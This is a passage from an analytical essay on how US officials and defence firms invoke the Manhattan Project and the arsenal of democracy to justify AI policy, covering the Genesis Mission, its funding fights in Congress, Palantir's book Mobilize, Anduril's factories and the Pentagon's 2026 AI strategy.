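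Asked at the same hearing what the Cold War taught about controlling nuclear know-how, the defence analyst Thomas Mahnken said that controls had slowed the spread of weapons because the relevant technologies were well defined and few people understood them. He had earlier described the competition over AI as vast, with "poorly-defined boundaries", so anyone who wants to guard AI as Groves tried to guard the bomb would first have to decide what to protect.

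### The executive order

President Trump made the comparison part of formal policy on 24 November 2025, in Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). He declared in its first section that America was in a race for dominance in AI and needed a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". He did not extend the comparison to secrecy, spending or command.

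The order set up the Genesis Mission, which Wright's department leads while the president's science adviser coordinates the other agencies. The mission is built around a computing system called the American Science and Security Platform. In outline, the plan is for the department to gather scientific data that the government has collected over decades, put them into a form that AI can use, and train models on them for particular fields, such as chemistry or fusion. AI agents would then propose hypotheses and test them in simulations on the national laboratories' supercomputers, and robotic laboratories would carry out some of the physical experiments. The results would be added to the data, and the cycle would start again.

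Trump's order does not mention AGI, the goal of the race the commission proposed. Dean Ball asked whether AI is more like a weapon or more like electricity. The order treats it more like electricity, despite the Manhattan Project comparison in its opening section.

Trump gave Wright a series of deadlines:

| Time allowed | Date | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 23 January 2026 | List at least 20 national science and technology challenges |
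| 90 days | 22 February 2026 | Identify the computing resources available from government and industry |
| 120 days | 24 March 2026 | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add more |
| 240 days | 22 July 2026 | Review the laboratories' capacity for robotic experiments |
| 270 days | 21 August 2026 | Seek to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge |
| One year | 24 November 2026 | Send the president the first annual report |

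Most of these tasks are lists, plans and reviews. Only the August deadline involved a working system, and Wright could meet it by trying.

The order has no budget. The phrase "subject to available appropriations" appears in it six times, and a close variant once. Only Congress can appropriate money, so every president's orders have the same limit. The Genesis Mission therefore began with whatever the department already had, and its director would have to ask Congress for the rest.

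### Gil's case and the Democrats' reply

That director is Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science and a former head of research at IBM. On 10 December 2025 he appeared before the House Science Committee with the directors of all 17 national laboratories. In his written statement, *Testimony of the Honorable Dr. Darío Gil* (Gil, 2025), he called the mission "our generation's 'Manhattan or Apollo-scale'" project and said its goal was to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade.

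Gil's main argument was that the laboratories could fall behind an adversary. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Clare Zhang, 2025), a report for the American Institute of Physics, quotes him telling the committee that "we just have to act like our lives depend on it". He said AI was already making some work 100, 1,000 or even 10,000 times faster. If an adversary changed how it worked and the laboratories did not, he argued, the adversary would end up a thousand times better, not just 10 per cent better.

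That overstates what such speed-ups can do. Running a simulation a thousand times faster does not speed up a whole research programme by the same factor, because scientists still have to build apparatus, run experiments and wait for results. The mission's own target, a doubling over ten years, is much more modest than the danger Gil described. A weaker version of his argument is reasonable, since a country that gets AI into its laboratories several years before its rivals would probably gain from it.

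The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, was enthusiastic. Babin (2025) said that the United States must not cede leadership to the Chinese Communist Party, and promised that AI would enhance scientists' work rather than replace them.

The Democrats mostly liked the idea but doubted that the administration meant to pay for it. Deborah Ross of North Carolina said the mission could double research productivity, but pointed out that the administration had proposed a 7 per cent cut to the department's Office of Science, terminated billions of dollars in grants and "fired world-class scientists". Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, objected in *Ranking Member Lofgren's Statement at Hearing on Genesis Mission* (Lofgren, 2025) to holding the hearing before Wright had testified. She wanted him to answer for the cancelled awards and the "mass firings and coerced departures" of the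 department's experts.

Others worried about the effects outside the laboratories. The news site MeriTalk reported that Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia blamed data centres for his rising energy bill, and that Bill Foster and April McClain Delaney urged Gil not to favour a small group of companies. Gil agreed with Foster and McClain Delaney. On energy bills, he pointed to nuclear power and to fusion plants in the early 2030s, neither of which would lower bills in Virginia soon.

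Ross's objection is the hardest to reconcile with the comparison. The wartime government recruited physicists as fast as it could find them. It would be hard to claim the same urgency for a department that was losing scientists, unless AI could make up for the loss, and in December 2025 that was still a promise.

### Money and results in 2026

Gil did tell the committee about a first round of awards, worth $320 million and mostly for the national laboratories. Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, got $30 million to lead a consortium building scientific models that improve themselves. Four laboratories shared $40 million for the American Science Cloud, a service for distributing models and data to other researchers. Zhang found that the awards appeared to mix new work with programmes the department had already planned, some of which had opened to applicants in 2024. Some of the money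 came from a budget law that Congress passed in July 2025, four months before the Genesis Mission began. The law provided $150 million for the department's scientific AI and $115 million for AI at its nuclear weapons agency.

The mission grew quickly after that. In March 2026 the department offered $293 million for work on 21 challenges, and it received more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. In July it picked nearly 300 projects from all 50 states, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). An October round included $159 million for larger, second-phase projects and $96 million for early-career researchers, according to Graham's *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026). Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) also described a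 $1 billion information-sharing partnership with Japan.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, gave the largest figure in his *Statement before the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology* (Kratsios, 2026) on 22 July. He said that the Energy Department and other agencies were mobilizing "more than $5 billion in total commitments", but not how much of this was new money or over how many years they would spend it. Given how the first $320 million came together, it would be unwise to assume that Congress added the $5 billion for Genesis.

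Congress has been reluctant. The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office in the 2027 budget, and both chambers refused, as Wilkinson (2026) reported in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. A Senate draft from November would allow much less, up to about $467.8 million, though its scope is slightly different because it covers Genesis work across three offices. In late November lawmakers had not agreed on a final figure, and the department was running on stopgap funding that expires on 11 December. Groves had used secrecy to avoid this kind of bargaining, but Gil told Wilkinson, "We are limited by funding," and said that he had no bigger priority in his life than Congress.

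The first-year results are harder to judge. The Department of Energy's anniversary *FACT SHEET* (2026) lists resources and activities: 297 research projects at 369 institutions, 20 participating federal agencies, and $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing from industry. The department also switched on a new supercomputer, Lux, at Oak Ridge in less than a year. For two of the projects it highlights, the fact sheet describes what researchers will do, which is to speed up the design and licensing of nuclear plants in one and simulate up to a billion electricity-grid scenarios in a day in the other.

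A year is a short time for such a project. Twelve months after Roosevelt approved the full-scale bomb plants, Groves was shutting down a faulty enrichment unit. But everyone who knew the Manhattan Project's purpose also knew what would count as success, whereas the Genesis Mission has 33 official challenges, up from 26, and no settled way to measure its target. Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists some more concrete aims, including quantum computers that are not prone to errors by 2028 and commercially viable fusion plants in the 2030s. Gil has also suggested judging the mission by its computing capacity, its data quality, how well its models solve problems and whether scientists use them. All four could improve a great deal without scientific output doubling.

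The executive order refers to AI throughout, but the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) and its other recent announcements now call the technology "Super Intelligence", or SI. They apply the term to ordinary research tools and computers, so it does not mean that the government has started a project to build superintelligence in the usual sense.

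### The comparison in Congress in 2026

Wright finally appeared before the House Science Committee on 10 June 2026. As Clare Zhang (2026) reported in *Energy Secretary Takes Heat in First House Science Hearing*, Foster accused the department of imposing a "Genesis tax" on its other research. Wright replied that Genesis took nothing from that research because its AI tools were useful in every field.

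Wright's reply doesn't really meet the objection, because a tool can be useful to biologists even if the department pays for it out of the biology budget. And when another Democrat asked about a proposed 54 per cent cut to biological and environmental research, Wright defended it as moving money to where it would do the most good, and gave better hurricane tracking by Genesis as an example. In November, Gil was still denying that his office had diverted research funds, according to Clare Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026).

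Jay Obernolte of California, a Republican supporter, asked how anyone would know that research productivity had doubled. Wright suggested looking at the speed of drug discovery, or getting $2 trillion worth of research progress a year for $1 trillion. Drug discovery can be timed, but the second measure would require someone to put a dollar value on research progress, and Wright did not explain how.

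By July the administration was also drawing on a different precedent from the 1940s. In his prepared statement, Kratsios called Genesis the "crown jewel" of American AI for science but never mentioned the Manhattan Project. He looked back to Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's science adviser, who had overseen the early bomb research and in 1945 wrote *Science: The Endless Frontier*, the report that shaped government support for basic science in peacetime. Kratsios did use the language of mobilization, saying he wanted the government to "mobilize the full force of our enterprise around national challenges" and bring discovery and manufacturing back together, but he did not compare this effort to the wartime factories.

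Bush's report is the better precedent for what Genesis does. It led to long-term public funding for scientists at many institutions, working on many problems. Genesis is roughly similar, with 297 projects at 369 institutions, and Gil calls it a "decade-long endeavor". But Rick Stevens, who directs computing research at Argonne National Laboratory, still compares the mission's urgency to the Manhattan Project's in GovCIO Media & Research's *Inside DOE's Genesis Mission to Power AI-Driven Science*.

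One bill, the GENESIS Act, would indirectly write the comparison into law. wtfvote.us' *GENESIS Act* records that Mike Kennedy, a Republican from Utah, introduced it on 2 December 2025 and that the House referred it to the Science Committee. According to AIP's *Growth, Energy, and National Excellence through Science, Innovation, and Security (GENESIS) Act*, the bill is meant to give the executive order the force of law, presumably including the sentence about the Manhattan Project. It had two Republican co-sponsors and no Democrats. Six months later, Gil told Axios that the mission still needed more money and a bipartisan law to outlast the administration.

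### Customer or owner

In December 2025 Zhang Zhipeng criticised the order's comparison in a *South China Morning Post* article, *Likening Trump's AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken*, arguing that the important difference was ownership. In the 1940s the federal government seized the land, hired the scientists, set the agenda and controlled the patents, even though companies such as DuPont took part. Now, Zhang wrote, America had "devolved from a sovereign owner to a mere tenant", queuing to buy technology that it neither controlled nor understood.

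Zhang cited the text of the order, which provides for access to "proprietary" datasets, leaves the department to work out who will own the resulting inventions, and directs Wright to look for computing resources among industry partners. He read its repeated phrase about appropriations as a sign that Washington could not guarantee the money.

Some of this argument is weak. The order lists proprietary data alongside open data and the government's own, which it calls the world's largest collection of scientific datasets. An instruction to write rules on ownership also does not settle what the rules will be, and an owner would need them as much as a customer would. Zhang's point about money was stronger, as the following year's budget fight showed.

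Gil's testimony that month contains the department's best answer to Zhang, though it was not a reply. Gil said that private companies carry out nearly 70 per cent of the country's trillion dollars of annual research and development, so the government could not match the scale of the computing revolution alone. He said it could still contribute 40,000 scientists and engineers, the world's three most powerful publicly tested supercomputers, and the laboratories' lasers, light sources and other instruments. Companies may share in models trained only on public science, but he promised that the department will not export to them any model that contains classified information.

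That answer is strong for scientific data and equipment but weaker for the general-purpose models that companies train at their own expense. The department's nuclear weapons agency runs an OpenAI model on its classified systems, and Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* reported that the promised speed depends on access to Silicon Valley's large AI supercomputers. Industry's $2.5 billion contribution consists partly of model access and tokens, the units by which companies meter the use of their models. "Customer" is a fair description for this part of the mission, and Clark had told Congress much the same thing more diplomatically.

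A commentary in China-US Focus went further and argued that no country can monopolize technology any more, because knowledge, talent and capital move too freely. That claim is too sweeping. At the June 2025 hearing, Torres had pointed out that only one company, ASML, makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and Clark thought China was several years from matching them. ASML is Dutch, however, so the monopoly is not American.

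How much ownership matters depends on what the government wants the models for. A national laboratory can do good chemistry with a rented model, so Zhang's criticism weakens the Manhattan Project comparison more than it weakens the case for the Genesis Mission. The criticism would be far more serious for the programme the commission proposed in 2024, whose whole purpose was to acquire AGI before China did.

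## The case for a new arsenal of democracy and industrial mobilization

The government's dependence on private companies is awkward for people who compare AI with the Manhattan Project, but it suits those who invoke the arsenal of democracy. Private companies made most of the weapons in the 1940s, and these advocates usually recommend that the Pentagon buy more from such companies and interfere less. They believe the United States won the war in its factories and must again out-produce its rival, now China. Sean Durns, in the Washington Free Beacon's *Wake-Up Call for a Sleeping Giant*, writes that "industrial power wins wars" and quotes Stalin's 1943 toast to American production. Historians dispute how much production explains the victory, but the advocates mostly treat the question as settled.

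The slogan "a new arsenal of democracy" covers two claims about AI. Some people mean that AI will help American factories make weapons faster. Others mean that the country must mass-produce AI capacity itself, in the form of data centres, chips and electricity. The first claim would lead a government to change how it buys missiles and drones, and the second would lead it to speed up permits for data centres and power lines.

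### The wartime companies in *Mobilize*

*Mobilize: How to Reboot the American Industrial Base and Stop World War III*, published by Shyam Sankar and Madeline Hart in March 2026, makes the weapons argument most fully. Both work for Palantir, Sankar as chief technology officer and Hart as a deployment strategist. Palantir sells data-analysis and AI software to armed forces, intelligence agencies and companies, so it stands to gain if the Pentagon buys more commercial software. Fortune (2026) reported that Palantir held a $10 billion Army contract and put the company's value at roughly $350 billion.

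Hudson Institute's *Mobilize* (2026) is the transcript of a public discussion in which Sankar, a trustee of the Washington think tank, described the book. One of his wartime examples is Saginaw Steering Gear, a car-parts maker that had never built a weapon. He says it worked out how to make one in a hundredth of the time the Army had needed. General Mills, the cereal company, had a division that built grain-processing machinery, and what its engineers learned there helped them make torpedoes. Sankar says that when the Army gave companies its specifications for machine guns and anti-aircraft guns, they improved productivity and cost by ten to a hundred times.

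He also defends the waste in wartime production. American companies built 154 different airframes during the war, and he thinks only about ten were decisive. Nobody knew in advance which ten, "otherwise we would have only built 10". The scientists on the bomb project used similar reasoning when they pursued four methods of making its explosive material at once.

Sankar and Hart's heroes are "heretics", people who defied the military bureaucracy. Andrew Higgins, who built the landing craft that put Allied troops ashore on D-Day, spent years fighting the Navy's Bureau of Ships. According to Durns, the Navy at first dismissed the winning design as the work of "some nut".

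Sankar concludes from these cases that innovation comes from production, an idea he credits to the writer Arthur Herman. A company that makes something every day finds better ways to make it, and a country that sends its factories abroad eventually loses the inventions too. He thinks Americans deceived themselves after the Cold War when they expected to invent things while other countries manufactured them.

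### Why the factories declined

The book's warnings about China mostly concern quantity. Durns cites estimates that China has 232 times the shipbuilding capacity of the United States, and that in 2024 one Chinese firm built more tonnage than American yards have since the Second World War. Sankar told the Hudson audience that the United States may have eight days of weapons for a war with China, when it needs 800. He also said the fighting in Ukraine used up ten years of production in ten weeks.

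Some of these figures are less precise than they sound. In *The Business of American Military Deterrence*, the introduction to a Wall Street Journal interview with Sankar, Jenkins applies the eight-day estimate only to anti-ship missiles in a war over Taiwan. He also writes that Ukraine fires more artillery shells in two months than the United States makes in a year. That rate is alarming, but far lower than ten years' output in ten weeks. Sankar did not tell the Hudson audience which weapons he meant.

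Sankar mainly blames the way the Pentagon buys weapons. It is the only American customer for most of them, a position economists call monopsony, so its rules shape the whole industry. Sankar (2025) told the Senate Armed Services Committee that over-detailed requirements and regulations had created a "Great Schism", in which innovative companies left for larger commercial markets and the specialist contractors who stayed grew bloated without competition.

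At a 1993 Pentagon dinner known as the Last Supper, Deputy Defense Secretary William Perry told executives to prepare for permanently lower spending, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026). Mergers over two decades then reduced more than 75 firms to five dominant contractors. *Mobilize* traces the trouble much further back, to the years between the world wars, and is especially critical of Robert McNamara, who introduced central budgeting and planning methods as defense secretary in the 1960s.

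Sankar particularly regrets the loss of what he calls dual-purpose companies, which made their money from civilians but also had a military business. Chrysler built missiles as well as cars, and Ford made satellites until 1990. He thinks such companies brought the habits of a competitive market into defence work. His example is Fairchild, which sold 96 per cent of its integrated circuits to the Apollo programme in the late 1960s. Its co-founder Robert Noyce still took no more than 4 per cent of its research money from the government, so that officials could not direct the research. Cheap commercial chips later made precision-guided weapons affordable.

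These Cold War examples are hard to reconcile with Saginaw. If a steering-gear company with no military experience could make guns so quickly, the country needed plenty of good civilian factories more than it needed companies with permanent defence divisions. Saginaw is therefore stronger evidence for Sankar's call for more American manufacturing than for his complaints about Pentagon contracts.

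Sankar blames regulation for holding back American drone makers. He says that American engineers invented the modern military drone, but officials controlled its export as if it were a missile, and aviation rules stopped civilian operators from flying drones out of sight. In his account, American makers lacked a large commercial market and so never reached the volume that would have cut their costs, while the Chinese company DJI did reach it.

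### More orders, more money and AI

Sankar and Hart want the government to order weapons in much larger numbers. The Tomahawk cruise missile, a 1980s design, costs between $1.4 million and $2 million. Sankar argues that nobody will rethink how to make it while orders stay around 600, but that an order of 2,000 might justify new machinery and suppliers. He also wants the armed forces to treat missiles as consumables and schedule each one's test firing before buying it, so that the factory always has a replacement to build.

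He supports a defence budget of about $1.5 trillion, up from nearly $1 trillion now. He admits that he has changed his mind, as he used to say that the Pentagon had enough money, or even too much. He now thinks that reallocating the existing budget is politically unrealistic, and that finding out what works requires some over-investment, as with the 154 airframes. When asked about the deficit, he said it would not matter if the country did not survive.

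Sankar wants AI to make up for China's lead in manufacturing. He says he wants to make an American worker 50 times more productive than any other, which could make it cheaper to build things in the United States. He describes a parts manufacturer that used AI to cut production planning from weeks to minutes. Its machines had stood idle during planning, so the faster process let the company make more parts, and it hired a third shift of workers.

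That is one company, and an unusually favourable case. A factory that already runs day and night would gain much less from faster planning, because its machines limit its output. Sankar fairly calls the figure of 50 "a directional ambition", but he offers no measurement close to it.

Sankar's argument doesn't require AGI. He says some inventors of AI believe they are building a god, and that this belief rests on faith. He would rather listen to artillery officers, nurses and factory workers who use the technology. He and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission both compare the present with the 1940s, but the commission wanted a race to one system, while Sankar wants ordinary uses of AI in many factories.

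The book says less about how the wartime government made all those companies work together. Roosevelt's War Production Board did more central planning than any peacetime Pentagon has attempted, but Sankar and Hart joke that the Pentagon has tried central planning and found that Americans are "bad commies". The advocates want the output of wartime mobilization without most of the compulsion. In April 2026, however, Palantir published a 22-point manifesto that Fortune described as backing the draft.

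### Technology executives in uniform

On 13 June 2025 the Army swore Sankar into its Reserve as a lieutenant colonel, along with three other executives: Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer of Meta; Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; and Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief. The four formed Detachment 201, also called the Executive Innovation Corps. The U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) describes them as part-time senior advisers who would help bring commercial technology into the forces. The number refers to the code a web server sends when it has created something new.

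The Army often gives doctors and lawyers direct commissions, but usually below the rank of lieutenant colonel. Most officers reach that rank well into their second decade of service, and many who hold it command 300 to 1,000 soldiers, according to Task & Purpose's *Army bringing in big tech executives as lieutenant colonels*. The executives were to get up to two weeks of training.

The Army claimed a wartime precedent. Colonel Dave Butler, a spokesman, said in Breaking Defense's *Palantir, Meta, OpenAI execs to commission into Army reserve, form 'Detachment 201'* (2025) that the country had repeatedly brought in top talent in this way, though he named no one. "The difference is we used to do it in wartime," he said, adding that the Army was now acting before a war to prepare for one and deter it.

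In an essay about business leaders in government, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) compares them with William Knudsen of General Motors and the other "dollar-a-year men", whom Roosevelt recruited in 1940 on token salaries. The firm invests heavily in defence technology and wants looser rules for buying it. In the essay, the firm also notes that critics in 1940 derided the executives as oligarchs posing as patriots, so the worry about conflicts of interest already existed then.

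Unlike Knudsen, who gave up the presidency of General Motors to organize war production, the officers of Detachment 201 serve part-time and keep their careers. Sankar sold Palantir shares worth $367 million in 2024, according to Task & Purpose, and Meta was working with Anduril, a maker of autonomous weapons, to win an Army contract for headsets. Butler promised firewalls and said the officers would probably deal with broad subjects, such as recruiting technical staff, and stay away from large purchases.

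Their duties were vague at first, as Defense One's *The Army's not sure what its new 'Executive Innovation Corps' will actually do* (2025) reported. A year later the Army commissioned three more executives. The U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026) credits the first four with influencing the Army's analysis of munitions supply data, its investments in government-owned arms plants, and its plans for autonomous systems and counter-drone technology. This work is closer than recruitment policy to wartime production, and also to what Palantir and similar companies sell. That makes the firewalls matter more, but the Army did not explain which executives advised on which subjects.

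### Anduril's earlier arsenal

Anduril was using Roosevelt's phrase four years before *Mobilize* appeared. *Rebooting the Arsenal of Democracy* (Stephens, 2022), written a few months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, said that democracies lacked the technology to deter such attacks. Trae Stephens co-founded Anduril, previously worked at Palantir and is a partner at the venture capital firm Founders Fund. He openly presented Anduril as part of the solution.

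Stephens wanted companies to develop weapons with their own money, concentrate on software, and sell the finished product off the shelf. Traditional contractors instead wait for detailed specifications and charge the government for their hours, whether or not the product works. He noted that defence firms spent 1 to 4 per cent of their revenue on research, against 10 to 20 per cent at large technology companies. Like Sankar, Anduril blamed McNamara. An extract in Acquisition Talk's *Anduril releases mission document* (2022) calls McNamara's budgeting system arguably the most influential defence reform ever.

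Stephens's essay has little to do with the 1940s apart from its title. It promises to save taxpayers billions of dollars by doing more with less, whereas Roosevelt's arsenal raised output by using vastly more resources. Stephens also warns that no "secret government silo of advanced technology" will rescue the country in a war, which is almost the opposite of the lesson people draw from the Manhattan Project.

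Anduril later moved closer to the phrase's wartime meaning with *Rebuilding the Arsenal of Democracy*, a document that set out plans for a very large factory that could make many different drones and other weapons. TWZ's *"Hyperscale" Weapons Factory Vision Outlined By Anduril* reported that part of a $1.5 billion investment round would pay for it. The House committee on competition with China then gave almost the same title to a hearing in December 2024. Anduril's strategy chief testified there that the country's defence industry had failed to keep up with cheap robotics and AI (Brose, 2024, *Opening Statement of Christian Brose*).

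Anduril's Ohio factory, Arsenal-1, had a production line for the YFQ-44, an uncrewed combat aircraft, by the time reporters visited in March 2026. Cushman reports in *Anduril looks to commercial industry as it aims to scale* that workers can easily move all the equipment on the line to suit a new layout or a different product. Companies had to convert car plants to military work during the Second World War, whereas Anduril has tried to build a plant that is easy to convert from the start. Because the company uses investors' money, it needs large Pentagon orders to fill the plant.

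### The Pentagon's arsenal of freedom

In November 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth adapted the slogan, telling officials and contractors that he wanted to rebuild "the arsenal of freedom". He called the present "a 1939 moment or hopefully a 1981 moment" (Rev's transcript, *Hegseth at National War College*). Germany invaded Poland in 1939, while 1981 was the year Ronald Reagan became president and began increasing military spending in peacetime, so Hegseth was hoping for a buildup without a major war.

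Hegseth opened the speech by denouncing an enemy that governed by five-year plans, which he then identified as the Pentagon's own bureaucracy. He took the passage almost word for word from Donald Rumsfeld's speech of 10 September 2001. He promised bigger and longer contracts, a preference for commercial products, and fewer rules on testing and accounting. He also cancelled the department's system for approving military requirements, which often took over 300 days per document. He would accept now a weapon that met 85 per cent of its requirements, and improve it later.

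Sankar was in the audience, and in *War Footing* he welcomed the speech as a sign that the "Defense Reformation", his name for his own programme, was happening. *Mobilize*'s ideas and the Pentagon's overlap so much that they can't count as two independent judgements.

Hegseth then toured arms factories and shipyards in nine states between 5 January and 27 February 2026. *Hegseth Wraps Arsenal of Freedom Tour With Visit to Arkansas* (Olay, 2026), the department's own account, confirms that the tour's name refers to the arsenal of democracy. Hegseth promised to reform arms sales to allies, but they had a smaller part than in the Second World War, as he talked mainly about supplying American forces.

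Hegseth also asked for much less than wartime mobilization. CSIS's *Putting the Industrial Base on a Wartime Footing*, by Jerry McGinn and Cynthia Cook, distinguishes a wartime economy from a wartime footing. In a wartime economy, the state directs production and labour and gives military needs priority over consumers. On a wartime footing, the government prepares for war mostly through contracts, loans and subsidies, as the United States did during the Cold War. The United States spent 3.4 per cent of its national income on defence in 2024, low by its historical standards, and McGinn and Cook would like it to spend 5 per cent or more. They also point out that the Defense Production Act, the main law for steering industry in an emergency, had lapsed at the end of September 2025, about five weeks before Hegseth's speech.

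### The January AI strategy

The Department of War (2026) extended the wartime language to AI in a memorandum that Hegseth signed on 9 January. He ordered the forces to become "AI-first" and wanted officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". The strategy sets up seven lead projects, which it calls Pace-Setting Projects:

| Project | Area | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | Pair combat units with technology companies to test new ways of fighting with and against AI |
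| Agent Network | Warfighting | Develop AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes |
| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Speed up simulations that use AI |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | Replace fixed deterrence with changing pressure whose results commanders can interpret |
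| GenAI.mil | Administration | Give AI models to three million military and civilian staff |
| Enterprise Agents | Administration | Work out how to build and use AI agents for office work |

Each project has one leader, who reports progress every month and had six months to give a first demonstration. Hegseth also told the department's AI office to put the newest commercial models into use within 30 days of their public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Prus's *U.S. Department of War launches AI Acceleration Strategy to fast-track military adoption* reproduces the press release, in which Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, promised "a rapid wartime pace".

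The memorandum never mentions the Second World War. It uses wartime language to argue for moving quickly and accepting risks, and it says the way to win is through competition among small teams rather than central planning. None of its seven projects is a plan to make more shells, ships or aircraft. Only Open Arsenal is directly about producing weapons, and it concerns how quickly intelligence about an enemy can be turned into a weapon that exploits it. Doing this within hours might be realistic for a software update to a jammer or a cyber weapon, but not for a missile.

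Wartime analogies are also used in arguments about who controls the models. Hegseth directed that new AI contracts must allow "any lawful use", and the department later fell out with Anthropic over limits on its use of the company's models. At the Hudson Institute, Sankar sided with the Pentagon, arguing that unelected executives should not make policy. He drew a comparison with Theodore Hall, a young Manhattan Project physicist who gave secrets to the Soviet Union because he thought an American monopoly on the bomb was dangerous. The comparison is unfair to the companies because Hall secretly betrayed his employer to a foreign power, while a company that refuses to sell on certain terms does so openly, and the government can buy from another supplier.

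### Data centres as the arsenal

The strategy's paragraph on compute comes closer to the claim that AI capacity is itself the arsenal. The plan is to draw on the "hundreds of billions" that private investors are putting into AI. GovWin IQ's *A Wartime Approach to AI* (2026), a briefing for government contractors, predicts new data centres on military land. The reasoning is that if AI is going to do much of the work of armies and economies, the data centres that run it are as important as arms plants were.

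In the Washington Examiner article *Stop calling it the cloud. It's a factory*, Sracic (2026) argues that AI is a manufacturing process that runs on data centres, specialized chips and blue-collar labour, as steelmaking once ran on mills. The comparison is useful to people who want to build data centres, because many towns that would resist another warehouse full of computers might welcome a factory.

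A data centre resembles a factory in some ways. It takes in large amounts of electricity and produces something that customers pay for by quantity, and whoever has more data centres can produce more. It can also switch from civilian to military work much faster than a car plant could, since the same chips can run a shopping assistant and a battle simulation within hours of each other. But a data centre can't make shells, and its output adds to military strength only when somebody uses it to design, build or operate something else. A country could therefore lead in compute and still run out of missiles.

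The jobs comparison is weaker. A steel mill employed thousands of people for decades, while most of the manual work at a data centre ends when the building is finished. Even Sankar told the Hudson audience that he was glad of those construction jobs but thought they were short-lived. The jobs he cares about are in factories that use AI.

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper published in June, argues that democracies should build AI infrastructure together. America's biggest technology companies were due to spend some $670 billion on such infrastructure in 2026, or about 2 per cent of national output. In May 2025 almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appeared to have less computing power than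 one Amazon site in Indiana.

The paper's main finding, from a financial model, is that building quickly matters more than cheap power or tax breaks. A one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, or over 5 per cent of its value. Doubling electricity prices would cost less. The United States and the United Arab Emirates rank highest because large projects get built fastest there, but a year's delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India.

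The introduction to *The Compute Coalition* resembles the arsenal argument but does not make a comparison with the Second World War. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy call the construction boom one of the largest "peacetime industrial mobilizations" in history and write of what the "free world" can do. They argue that no single democracy can build enough, whereas Roosevelt proposed that one country would supply the rest. They want allies to contribute land, power, capital and parts of the supply chain, and they ask governments for faster approvals and closer cooperation. One difficulty is that they rank the United Arab Emirates, which is not a democracy, among the two best places to build.

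### Who benefits from the comparison

Nearly everyone who makes these arguments stands to gain from them. Palantir and Anduril want contracts, venture capital firms want their defence investments to pay off, data centre builders want permits and electricity, and the Pentagon wants a bigger budget with fewer conditions.

The journalist Bernice Yeung's investigation for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists covered nine AI companies with more than $5.8 billion set aside for their Pentagon work in the last fiscal year. Their spending on defence lobbying rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. Donations from the companies and their employees to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy rose by about 60 per cent between 2022 and 2024. The five largest contractors still spend far more. Several senior officials also come from the industry, including the Army's under secretary,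 who used to work for Anduril.

Yeung's interviewees think talk of national danger is part of the sales effort. Emile Ayoub of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, told her that leading AI companies had framed heavy regulation as a national security liability. Roberto González, an anthropologist at San José State University, compared the boom to the California Gold Rush, except that the money comes from taxpayers. Elke Schwarz, who studies military AI at Queen Mary University of London, argues that the Pentagon's new preference for speed and risk mainly suits the investors behind the start-ups.

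Mitch Jones of Food & Water Watch, an environmental group that campaigns against large data centres, makes a similar charge about permits. He writes in Naked Capitalism's *The AI Race With China Is a Lie Told by Big Tech* (2026) that talk of a race gives technology companies licence to damage communities for private gain. He argues that if China isn't racing for the same thing, the United States doesn't need such enormous data centres to beat it.

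A financial interest doesn't make an argument false, however. Andrew Higgins wanted to sell landing craft to the Navy, and he was right about the boats, while the officials who resisted him were wrong despite having nothing to sell. If the Navy had ignored everyone who stood to profit, it would have gone without the best landing craft for its beach assaults.

People with less to gain support much of the companies' diagnosis. McGinn and Cook agree that the Pentagon buys too slowly and couldn't sustain a long war. Erin Dumbacher of the Council on Foreign Relations told Yeung that many defence leaders, under many administrations, had known that commercial technology was ahead of the military's. Dumbacher isn't a complete outsider, since she once worked for In-Q-Tel, the intelligence agencies' investment fund. Frank Kendall, who ran Pentagon purchasing under President Obama, thinks armed forces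 will adopt any technology that gives them an advantage.

The companies' remedies have much less outside support than their diagnosis. One remedy they favour is the "other transaction" agreement, a flexible contract that avoids most of the usual rules on competition and accounting. The Pentagon signed about 1,700 of these in 2019 and 7,400, worth $18 billion, in 2024. Kendall encouraged them in some cases but warned Yeung that they risk corruption and contracts too poorly written to enforce. McGinn and Cook, who want the Pentagon to buy faster, concede that it has no clear way to measure how often such prototype deals lead to weapons that the forces use.

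The case for light regulation of AI is weaker still. A shortage of missiles may justify ordering more of them, and perhaps reducing the paperwork, but it has no bearing on whether a new AI model should undergo safety tests before release. Sankar's story about drones shows that badly chosen rules can let China take over a market. To extend the point to AI, he would need to show that a particular rule is having the same effect on American models, which currently lead the world.

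## The case that the Manhattan Project is a warning

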